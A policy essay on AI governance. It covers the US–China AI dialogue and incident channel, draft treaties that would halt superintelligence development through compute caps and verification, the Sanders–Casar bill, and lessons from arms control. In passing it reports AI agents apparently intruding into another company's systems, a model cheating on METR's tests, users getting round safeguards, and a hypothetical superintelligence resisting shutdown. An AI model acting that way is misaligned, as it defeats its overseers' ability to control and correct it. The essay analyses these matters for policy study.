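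Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that arms control is a good model for writing AI rules but a bad one for enforcing them. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and visible facilities, while the data, algorithms, chips and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy. He points out that within a year of US restrictions on chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for a Huawei phone.

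Amir is right about algorithms and talent, which inspectors cannot count. But training a frontier model also takes many chips, and these are much more concentrated than he suggests. SMIC's progress means that a treaty would have to cover Chinese factories as well as those in Taiwan, but making a phone chip is much easier than making tens of thousands of the best AI chips. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own supply, though he was defending his government's export controls at the time. If he is right, governments have some time to set up a chip register before there are many more factories to watch.

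Amir would rather focus on restraints that benefit each country even if its rivals cheat, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal decisions and having a direct line for emergencies. These would need little verification. But a country may not always benefit from keeping humans in charge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A general who thinks the enemy has taken humans out of its decisions will be tempted to do the same, and would then want verification as much as any party to a pause.

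### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but little came of them. Talks resumed in September 2026, during trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within those negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

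The two governments describe the agreement in nearly the same terms, apart from its name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that both leaders agreed to use the term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless in talks, but a treaty would need an agreed definition of the technology it covered.

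The announcement did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents might qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

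Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took a week after the July attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

Such a channel has a nuclear precedent. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to warn others if radioactive material from an accident has reached or may reach them and could endanger their people. The warning must give the time, place and likely cause of the accident, and describe what has escaped. An AI agreement could copy this structure, but require warnings about unauthorised intrusions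 into another country's computers.

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese examiners used similar tests, each could better understand the other's results, but the exchange would not oblige either country to test anything.

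Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This agreement is broader than a statement from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the 2024 statement was in writing, and VOA reports that the new agreement did not appear in any document released after the talks.

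According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a person would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because, while an inspector can count missiles, nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation carefully or approved it after half a second.

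In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries were also disputing the hardware that a verification scheme would count. China threatened to retaliate for the American restrictions of 16 November, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could strain the truce. At the Asia-Pacific summit that week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

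So far the dialogue includes no limit on AI development, no inspections and no exchange of data about chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

The United States and China could go a little further by exchanging lists of their largest data centres. Each can already see most of the other's from space, so the lists would reveal few secrets, and each country could check the other's list without sending inspectors. This would be a small version of the declaration that nuclear safeguards start with. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

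## Drafting a halt and the conditions for ending it

Researchers and legislators have already written texts that would go much further than the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. A sister text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has nearly the same limits but a different governing council.

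### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors cannot safely test for that ability, so the draft restricts training runs, which they can measure. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that a person carrying more than a certain amount of a drug intends to sell it.

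| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The last rule prevents companies from greatly improving the models they already have. It limits each training run separately, so a drafter should add that successive runs on the same model count together. Otherwise a company could stay under the limit by doing ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each.

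These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At typical training efficiency, they would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden group of that size poses little threat to the main limit. But it would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, so someone with a stolen copy of a frontier model could illegally improve it on unmonitored chips.

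People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would no longer be safe once a model could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use or automate much of AI research. A halt would then have to restrict use as well as training. Since then, OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyberattacks, and METR has attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. Anyone adapting the draft today would have to decide whether to keep such models in service.

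### Who may allow an exception

Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a country that wants to allow a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the compute, and let the agency's staff see the data. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may begin, much as a 1938 American law let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't object. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, so an overworked reviewer wouldn't have to let a risky run through. The agency can also examine the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

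The treaty's executive council can make exceptions for work such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. An exception needs a two-thirds vote, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part. Five of the members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China are at first the only members of the council, and each has a veto. This is more realistic, because neither country is likely to let smaller ones outvote it on AI. But the vetoes make the rules hard to change. The head of the technical staff can tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country could restore the old limit by withholding its consent.

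### How a fixed cap erodes

A halt has to keep changing because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A run at a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP is then worth more each year:

value after t years = 10^24 × 3^t FLOP, at the efficiency of the starting year

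| Years since the cap began | What a run of 10^24 FLOP would once have taken | Cap that would keep ability constant | H100s that would need monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | More than 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | More than 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 or more |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | Every one |

If such a cap had taken effect when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a developer could legally train an equally good model by about November 2027.

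Lowering the cap every year would prevent this, but the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. After three years, inspectors would have to watch individual H100s. If the trend continued, they would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally wrong.

The pace could also change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If help from AI doubled the speed of this research, the cap would weaken as much in 18 months as it otherwise would in three years. But a halt might slow the research, because people test new methods by training models and would have fewer chips to do it on.

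Drafters disagree on how often to revise a cap. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for countries to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. They also describe an argument by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler for revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Each cut to the cap would outlaw some previously legal training, giving developers a reason to lobby against it.

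### Limits on research and what they cost

The draft agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Countries would forbid work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, which would presumably include methods for splitting a training run among many small groups of chips. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in a run, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

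According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to find out whether anyone was breaking the rules.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the limits might have to be fairly broad within AI. A technique that makes it cheaper to train a superintelligence might do the same for a model that reads hospital scans, so the limits could hold back both. They could also hold back safety research, because discovering how a model works may teach people how to build a better one. Governments would monitor thousands of scientists because of what they know. American law has treated nuclear weapons design information as secret since 1946, whoever produces it. But few people outside weapons work need that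 information, while almost everyone who works in AI can use improvements in training.

### What follows a breach

Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If these measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. The wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or air strikes, like those on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The threat of such an attack might deter a small country, but attacking the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

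The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that openly broke the agreement could exceed the cap within hours at a large data centre. A notice period for leaving, like the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would therefore need a rule that inspectors stay at the data centres until the period ends. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing models.

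### A treaty that stops development only after a bad test

Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty. Developers could continue above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

This would be much less disruptive than a general halt because it would stop only the projects that looked dangerous. But it depends on the tests being reliable. Scholefield and colleagues themselves call evaluation an immature science and report that Britain's institute does not think evaluations can certify that a system is safe.

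Suppose the institutes catch a dangerous model nine times out of ten, and developers build ten such models over several years. The chance of catching all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a missed model would cause a serious but limited accident, the institutes could learn from it and improve their tests, as aviation regulators do after a crash. But 35% is far too low if a single missed model could kill everyone.

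A drafter must also choose what happens when a test result is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Luca Righetti suggests tests that would clearly persuade the public that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to supply evidence of safety before continuing. Under their rule, a conditional treaty could stop nearly as much as a general halt, because nobody yet knows how to supply that evidence for the most capable models.

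### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, ten times the cap in the draft agreement. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold each year.

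After the pause, companies would need the department's approval both to develop advanced models and to deploy them. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Executives who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their companies could lose the right to operate.

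The ban on modifying covered models should allow safety repairs during the pause, perhaps with the department's consent, because developers sometimes retrain a model to fix a fault or make it refuse dangerous requests.

The definition of superintelligence changed before the sponsors introduced the bill. In a 3 September summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Critics could argue that this already described existing chatbots. When the bill was introduced on 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity. The newer wording is narrower,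 but a court would still have to decide which domains count and which humans to compare the AI with.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposed the bill when Sanders and Casar announced it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary. But he thinks a permanent ban is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He prefers a rule that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested, under which developers could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. That would give companies a reason to work on safety, whereas under a permanent ban only Congress could let them continue, however much they had learned.

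The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would take effect whether or not it reached any. The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Both versions were still in committee in November, and they expire when the new Congress meets in January. The incoming Democratic majorities could introduce the bill again, but they would probably need two thirds of each house to override a veto.

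### Writing the exit

The bill's pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. These conditions can be checked, but meeting them wouldn't show that anyone had learned to control the models. They also give the president a lot of influence, since a president could end the pause quickly with weak rules or prolong it by leaving the department short of staff.

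Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that address the danger itself. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and an international project would have to be ready to continue development carefully. None of these conditions has a defined measure. Experts may never agree, partly because they can't test a method on a superintelligence while building one is illegal.

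| | Scher and colleagues' agreement | Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops immediately? | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 | Nothing | Training or modifying models at or above 10^25 operations |
| What can continue? | Use of existing models, small runs and approved medium-sized ones | Development that satisfies the auditors | Smaller models and those already released |
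| Who can allow more? | The coalition, if neither the US nor China objects | The safety institutes | The new department, after the pause |
| What ends the stop? | Confidence that superintelligence can be built safely | The institutes accept the risk | The department has staff and rules, though the ban on superintelligence remains |

A drafter also has to decide what happens if the parties disagree about whether the conditions are met. If the United States and China must both vote to end a halt, either can prolong it indefinitely, whereas if both must vote to renew it, either can end it by doing nothing. People who fear superintelligence more than delay will want the halt to continue by default, while those who fear a permanent bureaucracy will want it to expire unless renewed.

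A halt could also end in steps. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Governments could raise the upper limit a little each time the laboratory showed it could control its latest model. Governments would learn more than during a complete stop, but they would also take some of the risk the halt was meant to avoid.

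### The nuclear test moratorium and the partial ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The halt rested on public promises, without a treaty. The talks stalled over inspections because instruments then often couldn't distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

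At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest man-made explosion ever. Soviet scientists must have been preparing for months during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

AI developers could prepare in the same way. A company that promised not to train could keep buying chips, collecting data and designing its next model, then start training as soon as the pause ended. A halt meant to last needs rules on such preparations, or at least a way for others to see them.

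In 1963 the three governments settled for a partial ban. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before, and kept developing new warheads. France and China didn't sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

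Governments could treat AI similarly by banning only the largest training runs, which need data centres that satellites can find. Developers would then put more effort into smaller runs, reinforcement learning and better algorithms. Models would keep improving, though probably more slowly, and governments would gain some experience of enforcing a limit together.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

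The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It sets no numerical limits and lets countries keep dangerous germs in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. Whether a laboratory is legal can therefore depend on what its scientists intend.

The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government was one of the convention's three official custodians, but it secretly expanded its own weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Soviet scientist who fled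 to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheating and could expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The convention has still had some value. More than 180 countries have joined, and no government openly defends having biological weapons.

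Large AI training runs are like nuclear tests, because others can detect them from a distance with the right equipment. Research on algorithms is more like research on germs, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building and most of it has peaceful uses. The compute cap would soon lose its effect without limits on this research, but those limits would be by far the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

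### The case for stopping

The main argument for a halt is that nobody knows how to control AI systems far more capable than people. As Scher and colleagues explain, a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by automated training, rather than from code developers write line by line. Nobody can reliably give the model a particular goal by editing those numbers. Developers haven't solved easier problems either. Users still find ways around safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and models still cheat on tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

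An error might also be impossible to correct. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft and engineers fixed the software. If a superintelligent system successfully resisted being shut down, people might not be able to make a similar correction. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, and governments would not license a nuclear plant with that level of risk.

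Some people inside the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the Sanders–Casar bill because "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Supporters also think that waiting would make a halt harder. More chips will spread around the world, governments may build secret data centres, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, people can copy it.

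### The case against

A long halt would delay whatever good advanced AI could do. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to cut the risk by almost 4 points. These figures leave out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for caution. They also assume that a halt can reduce the risk.

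Some critics doubt the danger. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, whom Marcus quotes, wants governments to deal with present harms and to "ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". Nobody has built a superintelligence or shown that one would turn against people, but a drafter can't wait for proof of an irreversible disaster. The disagreement is about how likely such a disaster is, and expert estimates vary too widely to settle it.

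One objection to a halt is that rivals may not stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that a halt has to include China and eventually everyone else. The objection is strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against a treaty that both the United States and China can verify.

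An authority that tracks chips and watches researchers could also abuse its power. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. A halt would also protect today's leading companies, because they could keep selling models above the cap while newcomers could not legally train models that large. Drafters could reduce that advantage by regulating prices or requiring the leaders to give others access to their existing models.

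Another objection is that a short pause would be enough if AI systems could do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that any system capable enough to solve the safety problem may already be dangerous.

### Would the two leading countries agree?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries about losing America's lead over China and believes that careful developers can build powerful AI safely. Yet in February 2026 he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and a month earlier Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A verified treaty would meet the condition both men set. But it would not address Amodei's objection that a pause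 is undesirable, and such a treaty may not be feasible while the technology for checking what chips are doing is still experimental. If companies paused first, as Eli Lifland and other critics want, the American ones could lose much of their lead before governments finished negotiating.

The American government firmly opposes a halt. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using the word as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have been giving a considered view of machines that surpass people. But his Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, according to The Standard, and a halt would be much stricter than a licence.

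China's position is less clear. Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay under human control, and his government has proposed a global AI organisation, but it would have no power to stop a model. China might gain from a halt that kept American companies from moving further ahead. It might also suspect that the halt was meant to keep it in second place, since American companies would still have the better models and most of the chips.

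Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign. They propose that countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grows.
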